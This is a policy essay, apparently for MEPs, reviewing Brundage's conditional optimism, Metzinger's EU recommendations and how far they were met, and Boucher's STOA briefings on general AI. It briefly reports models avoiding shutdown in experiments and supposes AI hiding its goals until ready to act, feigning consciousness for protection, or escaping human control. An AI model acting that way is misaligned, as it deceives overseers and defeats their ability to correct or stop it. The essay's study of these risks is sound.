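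Häggström's example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who in 2024 urged the United States to develop general AI as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner was hopeful about alignment but thought China would never hold back unless a clearly superior United States forced it to. When a reader asked for evidence that China might cooperate, Häggström admitted there was little evidence either way, but said a Communist Party nervous about the power of its own technology companies might not want to build something that could replace the Party.

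## What did Miles Brundage mean by conditional optimism?

Häggström worked out what might happen if people fail to give a superintelligence the right goals. In his essay for the collection by Bentley and colleagues, Miles Brundage asks what people would gain by succeeding. He writes in the opening paragraph of the English original, *Scaling Up Humanity*, that the risks had recently received a lot of attention, but there had been "little systematic discussion" of exactly how AI might do good in the long term.

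### The claim

Brundage claims that AI could benefit humanity enormously *if* people deal with certain problems. The most important is the control problem, an older name for roughly what researchers now call AI alignment, which for Brundage includes preventing damage while a system is still learning. In 2018 he thought it unlikely that existing AI would try to avoid a shutdown, though some later models have done so in experiments. People also have to keep AI from concentrating power and wealth in too few hands, and avoid races in which developers neglect safety to get ahead of each other. Brundage then assumes that they have managed all this and describes the benefits that could follow.

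Some invented numbers show how this differs from a forecast. Suppose that success is worth 100 to humanity, failure is worth −1,000, and never building advanced AI is worth 0. If success and failure are equally likely, the *conditional* value of AI, given success, is 100. The *expected* value, which counts the failures too, is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450.

A conditional optimist can accept both figures. A plain optimist expects things to go well, but that may not be reason enough to go ahead. With an 80% chance of success, the expected value is still −120, and it becomes positive only when the chance of success is above about 91%.

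Brundage doesn't always keep to the conditional claim. He also says he is arguing against the view that AI is too risky to develop, and calls AI an essential pillar of long-run human prosperity. The value of success alone cannot establish these claims, since with the numbers above people would do better to leave advanced AI alone. He would also need either an estimate of the chances of success, which he declines to give, or a good argument that humanity cannot have these benefits without AI. He assumes that AI is necessary for each benefit, but only as a working hypothesis.

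### Copying competence

The whole case depends on AI being competent at tasks that need intelligence while also being software, which people can copy and run faster. Until recently, only humans and animals were competent at such tasks. A hospital that needs another surgeon has to wait years for someone to train, whereas a company with enough hardware can start another copy of a program at once. Brundage's example is machine translation, where even a small improvement soon reaches millions of users.

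Brundage assumes, as Häggström does, that people could in principle give a powerful AI almost any goal, and that it may outperform humans. People could therefore one day direct a huge number of fast, competent systems at nearly anything, which he sees as a source of both risk and opportunity. Copying a system also copies its mistakes, so a flaw in a program that every hospital uses endangers patients at all of them at once, whereas a badly trained surgeon endangers patients at only one.

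### Faster completion of tasks

Brundage gives three reasons for optimism. Philosophical Disquisitions, in its notes to a January 2018 interview with him, calls them task expedition, improved coordination and a leisure society. Task expedition means getting things done faster, both things people could do anyway, given time, and things that may be beyond them because, for example, human memory is too limited. Brundage expects the largest effects in science and engineering, where he sees no clear limits except the laws of physics. He mentions stronger materials and cheaper energy, and doubts that ageing has to be a permanent part of human life.

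Something very close to what Brundage described has already begun in mathematics, with many copies of an AI working quickly on a problem that people had failed to solve. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though the credit is in dispute. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours, about as many as 490 Americans work in a year.

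In other sciences, researchers have to wait for results from the physical world. OpenAI also reported in November 2026, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, but laboratories still had to make the proteins and test whether they bound to their targets. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years for thinking and design and six for trials. An AI that did the thinking and design a thousand times faster would still only cut the total to just over six years. Similarly, researchers have to watch people or animals age to find out whether a treatment slows ageing. Better simulations might shorten some trials, but Brundage's comparison of computer and brain speeds has little bearing on how long testing takes.

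Finishing a task is also not always the goal. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted in September 2026 that AI could solve major problems. But in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

The 2018 interview also covered "speed mismatches", where AI speeds up one activity and others cannot keep up. Lawmaking is an obvious example. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that governments had a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" and worried that their early measures were at least a year behind the technology. Faster AI progress can therefore make Brundage's conditions harder to meet.

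### Monitoring agreements

The second reason concerns situations in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party has an incentive to cheat. Brundage argues that cooperation is difficult in these situations because nobody can watch closely enough to catch the cheats and people cannot read one another's intentions. AI could help to enforce agreements on weapons, the environment and cybercrime by sifting far more data than human inspectors can, including pictures from small, cheap drones.

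Suppose a country gains 10 by breaking a treaty and loses 50 if inspectors catch it. The country gains from cheating only if the chance of being caught is below 20%, so AI that raised this chance from 10% to 30% would give it a reason to comply. But the threat works only if someone can impose the loss. Brundage mentions North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Other governments knew broadly what it was doing but could not stop it.

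Brundage acknowledges that governments have often abused surveillance, and he proposes automating it as a safeguard. An official at the US National Security Agency might look up data for personal reasons, but auditors could check a program's code to make sure that it shows people only what they have a right to see. He also suggests homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data while it stays encrypted.

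In a simplified example, two factories hold 40 kg and 25 kg of a controlled material. Each adds a secret number to its figure, 1,000 for the first and 3,000 for the second, and sends the result to a computer. The computer adds 1,040 and 3,025 to get 4,065. An inspector who knows only that the secret numbers add up to 4,000 subtracts that from 4,065 and learns that the factories hold 65 kg in total. Neither the computer nor the inspector is given either factory's figure. Real schemes use much harder mathematics and can do more than add.

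This protects privacy, but it does much less to prevent repression. A government that can search encrypted messages for sales of centrifuge parts can also search them for criticism of the president. False alarms are another problem. If a system monitored 100 million people, 100 of them smugglers, and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag about 100,000 innocent people. Somebody would then have to look at their unencrypted data or punish them without looking. Automation also removes officials who would refuse an unjust order, along with the corrupt ones.

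Brundage warns in his conclusion that someone could use AI to build a worldwide authoritarian state of unprecedented stability. It would rely on automated surveillance and coercion, much the same abilities he hopes will enforce agreements. His proposal is more convincing for treaties between states than for watching whole populations, because states can negotiate what the system looks for and limit it to a few hundred sites.

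### A leisure society

Brundage, like Häggström, regards the mind as a physical system, and he expects that machines will eventually be able to do every job, though he gives no date. Societies would then have to renegotiate how people get an income. They might pay everyone a basic income, or ban the automation of some jobs because they think work is good for people. Some customers might still prefer a human worker.

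One possibility is a society in which nobody has to work for a high standard of living, and people spend their time on art, learning, games, children and friends. Brundage argues that life in such a society could be at least as good as any human life so far, because he sees no clear physical limit to providing that standard for everyone. He doesn't claim that this outcome is the most likely or the right one. Providing enough for everyone is plausible for housing and medicine, but less so for status or an exclusive view of the sea.

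The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar prediction in 1930. According to The Daily Economy's *Why Keynes Would Have Feared AI — and Why We Shouldn’t*, he expected 15-hour working weeks within a hundred years and suspected that people would struggle to know what to do with their free time. Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026) reports that annual working hours in the United States have fallen from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800. This did not raise unemployment. Paid work has fallen from about 30% of a person's lifetime to closer to 10%.

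Keynes's 15 hours a week is 780 hours a year, so with four years left in his forecast, Americans still work more than twice as much as he expected. People have taken a good part of the gains from higher productivity as income. More productive machines make more leisure possible, but laws, employers and habits help decide whether anyone gets it. Marginal Revolution suggests that governments declare an "AI dividend" of extra public holidays.

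AI's effects on work by late 2026 looked little like a leisure society. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total headcount had not clearly fallen. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, so AI may not be the main cause in Canada. Young people who cannot find a first job have free time, but they lack the income that makes Brundage's version of a leisure society attractive.

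Brundage has since become more ambitious about what AI could achieve and more worried about the transition. In October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that AI might make early retirement at a high standard of living easily achievable within years, provided governments distributed the gains fairly. He called ending the obligation to work one of the strongest arguments for building AI at all. But he worried about people who desperately want jobs, and thought a careless move to a world without work could lead civilisation to stagnate.

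The 2018 essay also considers the welfare of the machines. If AI systems can have experiences, a leisure society that made them suffer would resemble earlier ones that relied on slaves. Brundage finds it compelling that nobody should discriminate against a mind merely because it runs on a chip instead of a brain, though he allows that the material might affect what kind of consciousness is possible. He suggests designing systems that cannot suffer, even if they are conscious. Nobody knows how to check whether a system can suffer, which is one reason Metzinger wanted a moratorium instead.

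### Is AI necessary?

Brundage goes too far in supposing that AI is necessary for all three benefits. The United States cut working hours by 40% while becoming much richer, mostly before modern AI existed. Brundage concedes that politics alone could produce a leisure society, though a poorer one. As for coordination, the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty, and human inspectors checked compliance. AI may well be necessary for the extreme versions, such as a rich society in which nobody has to work.

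It also matters what kind of AI Brundage means. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that humanity should not build general AI or superintelligence, but something else instead. Narrow systems can already speed up research. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as planning a holiday, and it cannot escape human control. If such tools can provide most of the benefits of AI, people could have those benefits without first solving the hardest part of the control problem. However, general-purpose models have recently done work in mathematics that no narrow system had managed. It is still unclear how much of the benefit depends on generality, and Brundage's essay does not distinguish between narrow and general AI.

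### What could a legislator do with this?

Brundage's essay helps MEPs see what is at stake, though they can't solve the control problem by voting and the essay doesn't list measures as Metzinger's does. With the invented numbers, each extra percentage point in the chance of success is worth 11. If success were worth 1,000 instead of 100, each point would be worth 20, so a better possible future justifies spending more to make it likely.

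That can be a reason to wait. Suppose a ten-year delay lowers the value of success from 100 to 80 but raises its chance from 50% to 70%. The expected value rises from −450 to −244. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios, tries to lay out the steps to such a delay in *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

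Brundage has since worked on the conditions for the success he described. He joined OpenAI in 2018 and stayed for more than six years. When he left, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready for general AI. He opposed a race between democracies and autocracies because it would encourage everyone to cut corners. He also returned to the problem of monitoring, because countries will not sign an arms control agreement if proving compliance means giving away secrets.

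Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders with secure access to confidential information check leading developers' safety and security claims and assess their systems and practices against standards. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage still considers a great future plausible "if we play our cards right". He hopes audits will reduce the pressure to race by letting competitors trust each other to follow the same rules.

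Brundage suggests that legislators require audits when governments buy AI for health or defence, protect auditors who report findings companies dislike, and set up a body to audit the auditors, as the United States did for accountants after the Enron scandal. In an interview about the weaknesses of California's and New York's AI laws (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Scaling Laws*), he argues for examining whole companies and not only individual models. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

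One pitfall is that AI is changing faster than the methods for evaluating it, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Brundage also fears that auditors might do poor work to meet unrealistic deadlines. Even a good audit can only establish whether a company meets existing standards, and nobody yet has a standard that would guarantee control of a superintelligence. Audits do even less about the concentration of wealth, which Brundage's leisure society would have to prevent. Preventing it calls for taxes and other policies to share the gains. As a modest first step, CFG's *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* proposes that the EU test how well its labour markets could withstand sudden disruption by AI.

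## What did Thomas Metzinger ask the EU to do, and how much of it was done?

Thomas Metzinger's essay consists largely of instructions for legislators, while Brundage's has few. Metzinger is a philosopher of mind, known for a theory of how the brain produces the sense of being a self. His essay for the collection by Bentley and colleagues makes 15 recommendations in five problem areas. Recommendation 15, on the speed of government, has its own heading, but Metzinger moved it to research ethics in a shorter version, *Fifteen Recommendations* (2018).

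He published an expanded version in 2022, also called *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*. By then he thought it would not be "intellectually honest" to assume that the EU could achieve most of these goals in time, and he called seven recommendations especially unrealistic.

### The five problem areas

Metzinger begins with a race to the bottom in safety standards, the problem he thinks is least likely to be solved. If one country sets strict standards for AI research, companies can move the research to a country with lax ones, much as they move profits to tax havens. He asks the EU to write a European AI charter at once (recommendation 1), start work on a global one in parallel (2) and invest in international cooperation (3). Even countries that distrust each other may agree on what to avoid, so they could begin with the outcomes they all fear most.

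Metzinger calls an AI arms race arguably the most urgent problem. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. As they get faster, an army that waits for a human decision is likely to lose, so each side has a reason to give up human control. He asked the EU to ban research on offensive autonomous weapons on its territory and seek international agreements (4), fund research on how much autonomy is acceptable in purely defensive systems (5), and launch a major diplomatic initiative against an arms race (6).

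The third area is artificial consciousness. Metzinger asks the EU to ban research that aims to create it or risks doing so (7), fund research into what consciousness and suffering are (8), and fund work on the ethics of machines that might have them (9).

Under social cohesion, Metzinger worried about the steering of political views and about mass unemployment, which could reduce income tax revenue just as more people need benefits. He wanted the EU to distribute the gains from AI fairly (10), study a basic income or negative income tax (11), and research how to teach creative and social skills, at the right time, to workers whose jobs are threatened (12). He admitted that societies have almost never shared such gains fairly. Creative skills look less likely to protect workers now than they did in 2018.

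The last area is research ethics. Metzinger wanted to know when scientists should give up a line of research altogether, and cited the influenza researchers who voluntarily paused experiments on making a bird flu virus more transmissible. He asked for a code of conduct for AI researchers (13), a new generation of specialists in AI ethics (14), and new forms of government that could respond much faster (15). One possibility was a coordinating committee for AI that would give early warnings and keep track of the rules made by others.

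### Why ban research on conscious machines?

Metzinger uses the term "synthetic phenomenology" for the possible creation of conscious experience in artificial systems. Conscious experience is different from intelligence, since a chess program plays brilliantly but presumably experiences nothing.

His argument starts with suffering. In the 2022 version, he defines a negative experience as one that a conscious system would avoid if it had the choice. According to his theory of the self, a system suffers when it has a model of itself that it cannot recognise as a model. A thermostat registers that a room is cold, but such a system might experience being cold as its own state and be unable to distance itself from it.

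Such machines would also have no legal status and no ethics committee to represent their interests. Animals are in a similar position in some ways, but most people can at least recognise when a dog is in pain.

The argument also depends on copying AI systems, which Brundage saw as the source of AI's benefits. A million copies of a system that suffered constantly would together experience 24 million hours of suffering a day, or about 2,700 years. Metzinger calls this possibility an "explosion of negative phenomenology". Nobody can calculate how likely it is without a good theory of consciousness, and he writes, "It is unethical to run incalculable risks of this magnitude."

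The 2018 essay gives no end date for the ban. Metzinger later proposed a global ban lasting until 2050. In *Artificial suffering* (2021), he treats this as a starting point. As research progresses, governments could lift the ban early, extend it or allow only certain kinds of experience.

The weakest step in the argument is from "incalculable" to "unethical". A conscious machine might also enjoy its existence, and a million copies would multiply the enjoyment too. The case for a ban has to assume that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or that suffering is more likely. The first assumption needs an argument, though many people would accept it for beings that do not exist yet, since nobody is harmed by not being created.

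### Objections to the moratorium

There is no agreed test for consciousness, so an inspector could not tell whether a laboratory had broken the ban. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, accepts that no test exists and sees this as a reason for caution. He cites the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that people should take a risk into account even if its probability is well below 0.1%, and that the chance that some AI systems will be conscious by 2030 is much higher than that.

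This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that the risk is incalculable. But anyone who puts the chance below one in 1,000 has to be very confident in some theory of consciousness, and no theory is supported well enough to justify that confidence. Sebo and Long's argument is therefore a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that governments should ban the research. Showing that would require comparing a ban with less restrictive precautions.

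The lack of a test matters less for laboratories that announce what they are doing. A draft of the Commission's ethics guidelines, discussed below, mentions laboratories in France, the United States and Japan that say they aim to build artificial consciousness. A government could stop those laboratories, but it would have much more trouble stopping a company that says it is only building a better chatbot.

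The scope of the ban is also vague. In the 2022 version, Metzinger wrote that it should cover research that "indirectly and knowingly" risks creating consciousness, which would spare researchers who did so by accident. But he left recommendation 7 almost unchanged, and it still covers any research that "risks" doing so. A forum post, *Operationalizing the Metzinger Moratorium* (2025), adds that engineers may build the same structures just to make machines robust. For example, a warehouse robot might have an overheating signal that interrupts everything else until the robot cools down, which is sensible engineering but also roughly what pain does in an animal.

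A ban might also prevent scientists from learning what they need to know to lift it. Metzinger addresses this in recommendations 8 and 9 by asking for more research on consciousness, including computer models of it. But some scientists think consciousness is a kind of computation. If they are right, a sufficiently complete computer model of consciousness would itself be conscious, and following recommendation 8 would mean funding research that recommendation 7 forbids.

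*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the argument unsound as formulated and says Metzinger makes a category error about an explosion of "human-like suffering". But his definition of suffering covers any experience the system would rather not have, even one unlike any human experience.

By 2025 Metzinger considered "social hallucination" a more immediate danger. He expects many people to believe that AI systems are conscious when they very probably are not. This could harm people's mental health, or start political and religious movements to defend the rights of machines. He suggests forbidding language models to use the word "I", so that a chatbot would have to call itself "this model". This would be easy to do, but he doubts that it would help much once AI agents appear as lifelike avatars. He also warns that a conscious AI might be more dangerous to people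 than an unconscious one, and that an unconscious one might pretend to be conscious to gain protection.

### The Commission's expert group

In June 2018, three months after the collection came out, the European Commission appointed Metzinger to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. Its 52 members were to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies. Twenty-three came from companies, 19 from universities and ten from civil society, and Metzinger (2019) counted only four philosophers among them.

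The AI HLEG, as the group is known, published a draft on 18 December 2018 that contains several of his ideas. A section on long-term concerns lists artificial consciousness and general AI that improves itself without supervision, and describes their probability as perhaps very low but the potential harm as very high. A footnote warns of "large amounts of suffering" in machines. The passage on autonomous weapons warns of military situations in which people give up control almost entirely, which is very close to a sentence in his essay. That warning stayed in the final guidelines, so his essay, or at least his work in the group, probably had some influence on them.

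Much else was dropped. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* cites members as saying that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were asked to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry representatives then had the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" deleted, and the final text uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

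Different people opposed including the long-term risks. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if these risks stayed in. So it would be wrong to blame industry alone, and Metzinger now blames both "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists". Klöver and Fanta exaggerate when they write that the section "disappeared completely", because a short paragraph remains, calling for regular assessment of long-term concerns. Only a footnote to that paragraph mentions consciousness, general AI and superintelligence, along with the view of many members that they are unrealistic.

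Häggström (2019) writes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he helped Metzinger draft some passages near the end, none of which appeared in the final version. Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment.

Most of this account comes from people who lost the argument, and the lobbyist whom one member blamed for removing the red lines declined to comment. But Metzinger was not the only critic. Research Professional News' *Ethicist raises serious concerns about Commission approach to AI* (2019) reports that Christiane Woopen, who chaired the Commission's permanent ethics group, had written to the Commission's president about "serious concerns" over its early work on AI ethics.

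Metzinger took his complaint to the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, before the guidelines were published. He accused companies and politicians of "ethics washing", which means holding ethical debates to delay or replace regulation. He asked for 12.5% of the EU's AI investment to go to a European ethics hub and a network across all European universities. If he meant the €20 billion that Klöver and Fanta mention, this would have been €2.5 billion.

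Metzinger wrote an op-ed after the guidelines came out, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted as *Expert commentary*. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy, but he also considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

Metzinger was disappointed again in February 2020, when the Commission published a White Paper on how it might regulate AI. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. According to Peschl, a philosopher of science in Vienna, they also said that ethics was almost absent from the White Paper and that there were no plans to train specialists in it.

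### From red lines to law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does much of what Metzinger wanted the guidelines to do. It bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Robophilosophy's *A Decade Before Article 50* quotes the Act's duty to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. Three of the four red lines that Klöver and Fanta list therefore became law in some form.

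Metzinger wasn't necessarily responsible for this. Robophilosophy points out that the Parliament had asked another ethicist, Oliver Bendel, for advice on such disclosure ten years earlier. Governments, MEPs and campaigners had also been arguing about facial recognition for years.

The EU has also returned to some of the long-term risks. The Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the EU presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could do that many in about 12 days. Developers of such models have to test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, lists loss of human control among the risks they must assess. The Act's duties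 for these developers have applied since August 2025, and its timetable allows the Commission to impose fines from August 2026.

Metzinger had asked whether people should give up some kinds of AI research altogether. The Act instead lets developers go ahead if they manage the risks, and it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. It contains no rule about conscious machines.

The Act also illustrates his complaint about slow government. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them only after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring.

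The nearest thing to a global charter is a treaty by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can join, but China has not signed it. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU signed it that month. According to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion* (2026), the EU's final approval was awaiting MEPs' consent in February 2026. The treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet in use, so it would do little to stop companies from moving risky research to countries with lower standards.

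Both the Act and the treaty exclude military AI, which Metzinger considered most urgent. The Parliament called for a common legal position on autonomous weapons in September 2018. Since 2021 the European Defence Fund has refused to fund lethal weapons that attack people without meaningful human control, except for some defensive purposes. But member states can still develop such weapons with their own money, and years of UN talks have not produced a treaty banning them.

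The table compares each recommendation with the closest later measure. There is no evidence that the essay caused any of them. "Partly met" covers everything from a serious attempt to a small step.

| Recommendation | Nearest later measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. European AI charter | AI Act | Met |
| 2. Global AI charter | Council of Europe treaty | Partly met |
| 3. Invest in international cooperation | Treaty talks, and an international network of AI safety institutes that includes the EU | Partly met |
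| 4. Ban research on offensive autonomous weapons and seek agreements | Limits on EU defence funding, and UN talks | Partly met |
| 5. Fund research on acceptable autonomy in defence | Ethics checks on projects seeking EU defence money | Partly met |
| 6. Major initiative against an arms race | None on that scale | Not met |
| 7. Ban research that risks artificial consciousness | None | Not met |
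| 8. Fund research on consciousness and suffering | EU grants for research on awareness, including in machines | Partly met |
| 9. Fund research on the ethics of conscious machines | No dedicated EU programme | Not met |
| 10. Share productivity gains fairly | None, as taxes and benefits remain mostly national | Not met |
| 11. Study a basic income or negative income tax | Trials in member states, but no large EU programme | Partly met |
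| 12. Research well-timed retraining | EU fund for redundant workers, widened in 2021 to cover automation | Partly met |
| 13. Code of conduct for researchers | Voluntary guidelines of 2019 and a checklist of 2020 | Partly met |
| 14. Train specialists in AI ethics | EU-funded master's courses in human-centred AI, but no ethics hub | Partly met |
| 15. Faster forms of government | The Commission's AI Office, with a scientific panel that can alert it to risks | Partly met |

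The checklist in row 13 resulted from a trial that ended in December 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes it as a tool for developers to assess themselves, which is quite different from the code of conduct for researchers that Metzinger had in mind.

His pessimism was mostly justified. None of the seven recommendations he called especially unrealistic (2, 4, 6, 7, 10, 12 and 14) has been fully met, and three have not been met at all.

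The EU has funded some of the research on artificial consciousness that Metzinger wanted it to ban. In 2022 it began funding ASTOUND, a project to improve the social skills of virtual agents "through artificial consciousness", in the words of its full title. The project uses the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory of attention. In 2018 Metzinger cited a paper by Graziano on using that theory to engineer artificial consciousness as an example of the research he wanted to stop.

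The idea of red lines has won more support from politicians. Euronews (2025) reports that two MEPs, Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, joined ten Nobel laureates and several former heads of state or government in asking governments to agree by 2026 on which uses of AI to ban. By early December 2026, governments had not reached a binding global agreement.

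## What did the Parliament's AI studies of 2019 to 2022 say about general AI and long-term risk?

In March 2019, STOA published three briefings on AI. Philip Boucher, who had managed the 2018 collection and had trained as an AI programmer, wrote two of them. In June 2020 he expanded both into a study of more than 60 pages. His briefings and the study are together STOA's fullest treatment of general AI after the four essays.

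### Three waves

*How artificial intelligence works* (Boucher, 2019) divides AI into waves. In the first, experts wrote rules for a computer to follow step by step, as in a program that works out someone's income tax. In the second, which dominated in 2019, programs learn from data. Everything after that, including general AI and superintelligence, is speculative.

In the glossary of the 2020 study, Boucher defines superintelligence more loosely than usual, as AI with more general intelligence than "typical humans". A machine slightly cleverer than the average person would qualify. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues, 2020), another STOA study, uses an even looser definition that includes machines that only match people. An MEP who read both could easily think that experts who expect human-level AI also expect something far beyond it.

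Boucher describes several routes by which general AI might arrive. One is faster hardware, including quantum computers, which he mistakenly says could check a trillion combinations in a single operation. A quantum computer can represent all the combinations at once, but measuring it gives only one of them, and a random one unless an algorithm has first made the right answer more likely. The best general method, Grover's algorithm, takes about (π/4)√*N* steps to search *N* possibilities. For a trillion, that is about 785,000 steps, far fewer than checking each combination in turn but far more than one. Boucher is more cautious about the date, and doubts that useful quantum computers will exist within a decade.

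Another route is to let populations of neural networks compete and breed in a simulated world. A simulation could select for intelligence alone, whereas nature also had to evolve wings and immune systems. Boucher doubts that people would understand the resulting intelligence, because creatures without human bodies would face different problems and probably wouldn't develop a human-like language. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, he suggests that human intelligence requires life in human society, and therefore a human body.

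A third route is to copy a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons and roughly 150 trillion connections, into a computer. In the 2019 briefing, Boucher asks whether deleting such a copy would be murder and whether owning it would be slavery. He answers neither question, and the 2020 study omits both.

### Why Boucher thought general AI was far off

Boucher's main claim in 2020 was that general AI would need at least one "paradigm shift", however quickly existing methods improved. His reasons were that AI did not really understand the world, lacked human creativity, needed far more examples than a person to learn anything, and was poor at applying what it learned in one task to others.

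The last two were fair descriptions of most AI at the time, but they soon became outdated. Within weeks of the study, OpenAI released GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Boucher's speculative future systems included a program that recognises an unfamiliar animal after seeing two or three photographs. Ordinary chatbots can now do this, although they have already learned a great deal about animals from enormous amounts of data.

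The first two reasons are harder to test. Boucher argues that the appearance of creativity fades once people see that a program only follows instructions. But knowing how something works does not show that it isn't creative. Composers are imaginative even though their neurons follow the laws of physics. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which would count as creative work if a person did it.

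Boucher is also inconsistent about whether AI requires understanding. He adopts the European Commission's definition of AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour", and points out that it places no restriction on how they do so, but he also requires real understanding for general AI. That may be a good requirement for deciding whether a machine has a mind, but its behaviour matters more for deciding whether it could take over a job or escape control.

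### Runaway AI and slow surrender

The 2020 study has one paragraph on runaway AI. In one version, a machine develops its own goals and hides them until it is ready to act. In the other, it keeps the goal people gave it, such as making paperclips, and pursues it with disastrous results. Boucher cites Häggström's 2018 essay for the paperclip example but adds a possibility that isn't in it, that the machine enslaves people in paperclip factories. He says existing AI poses no such risk.

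He also finds it odd that nobody imagines a runaway AI turning out well, but Ray Kurzweil has spent decades predicting that self-improving machines will make human life enormously better. The study's references include one of Kurzweil's books.

Boucher is better on the gradual loss of control. In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, the second of his 2019 briefings, he describes the Air France crash of 2009, which killed 228 people. The pilots were used to the automatic controls and could not take over smoothly when these failed. The more reliable a system is, the less practice people get at doing without it and the less they trust their own judgement. He wonders whether this could become a slow "surrender" to machines that are not very capable.

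At that point he thought machines could gain autonomy without people losing any, for example by explaining the options and helping people choose. He was less hopeful in 2020, when he wrote that if people knew a general AI made better decisions than they did, they might come to rely on it for every decision. This could happen even if the machine wasn't hostile and its goal was well chosen. The danger also undermines his division between current and speculative AI, because it begins with autopilots and could end with general AI, with no obvious point where one becomes the other.

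### The rule for debating AI

Boucher observes that "AI" can mean a tool for diagnosing cancer early or self-replicating robots centuries from now, so people who argue about "the risks of AI" may be talking about different things. In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, he therefore asks that arguments "be grounded in the specific methods, contexts, timeframes and probabilities that they concern".

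Two invented examples show what this would require.

| | A missed cancer | A loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A network trained on labelled scans | A general-purpose model that can write and run its own code |
| Context | A hospital's screening programme | An AI company that uses the model for its own research |
| Timeframe | Now | Before 2040 |
| Probability | 3% of cancers, measured in a trial | 5%, estimated, with reasons |

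The rule is good because a speaker who fills in each blank has to commit to something that others can question. It applies to reassuring claims too. Boucher says there is no serious evidence for the usual prediction that AI will destroy some jobs but create better ones, and he calls it as fanciful as a society without work. In 2020 he also criticised people who dismiss worries about the future as unrealistic. He wrote that they may be right, but that dismissing these worries does nothing about the harm AI is already causing.

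Boucher does not follow the rule himself when he writes about long-term risk. He calls the self-replicating robots "unlikely" without saying how unlikely. Bird and colleagues write that most researchers consider it unlikely that a superintelligence would drive humans extinct, but give no figure or source. They are much more precise about employment, and repeat a 2013 estimate that 47% of American workers would probably see their jobs automated within 20 years, with a 99% chance for telemarketers.

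"Unlikely" covers too wide a range of probabilities to be useful to a legislator. With about 7.8 billion people alive in 2020, a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone amounted to 7.8 million expected deaths, and a one in a billion chance to about eight. The first risk would justify a large public programme, but the second would not justify any action.

The only probabilities for general AI in Boucher's 2020 study are in a footnote on Müller and Bostrom's survey. The footnote gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2045 and 90% by 2075, with superintelligence about 30 years later. Boucher mentions a view that Bostrom was too optimistic about the speed of progress, but adds that Bostrom predicted in 2014 that a machine might beat the world champion at Go within ten years, and that one did so in three.

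The footnote omits the most relevant result of Müller and Bostrom's survey, that respondents put the chance of superintelligence turning out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. The survey was small, but Boucher thought it good enough to cite for its forecast dates. An MEP who reads that experts expect superintelligence within the century should also learn that the same experts were worried about it.

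### What Boucher advised

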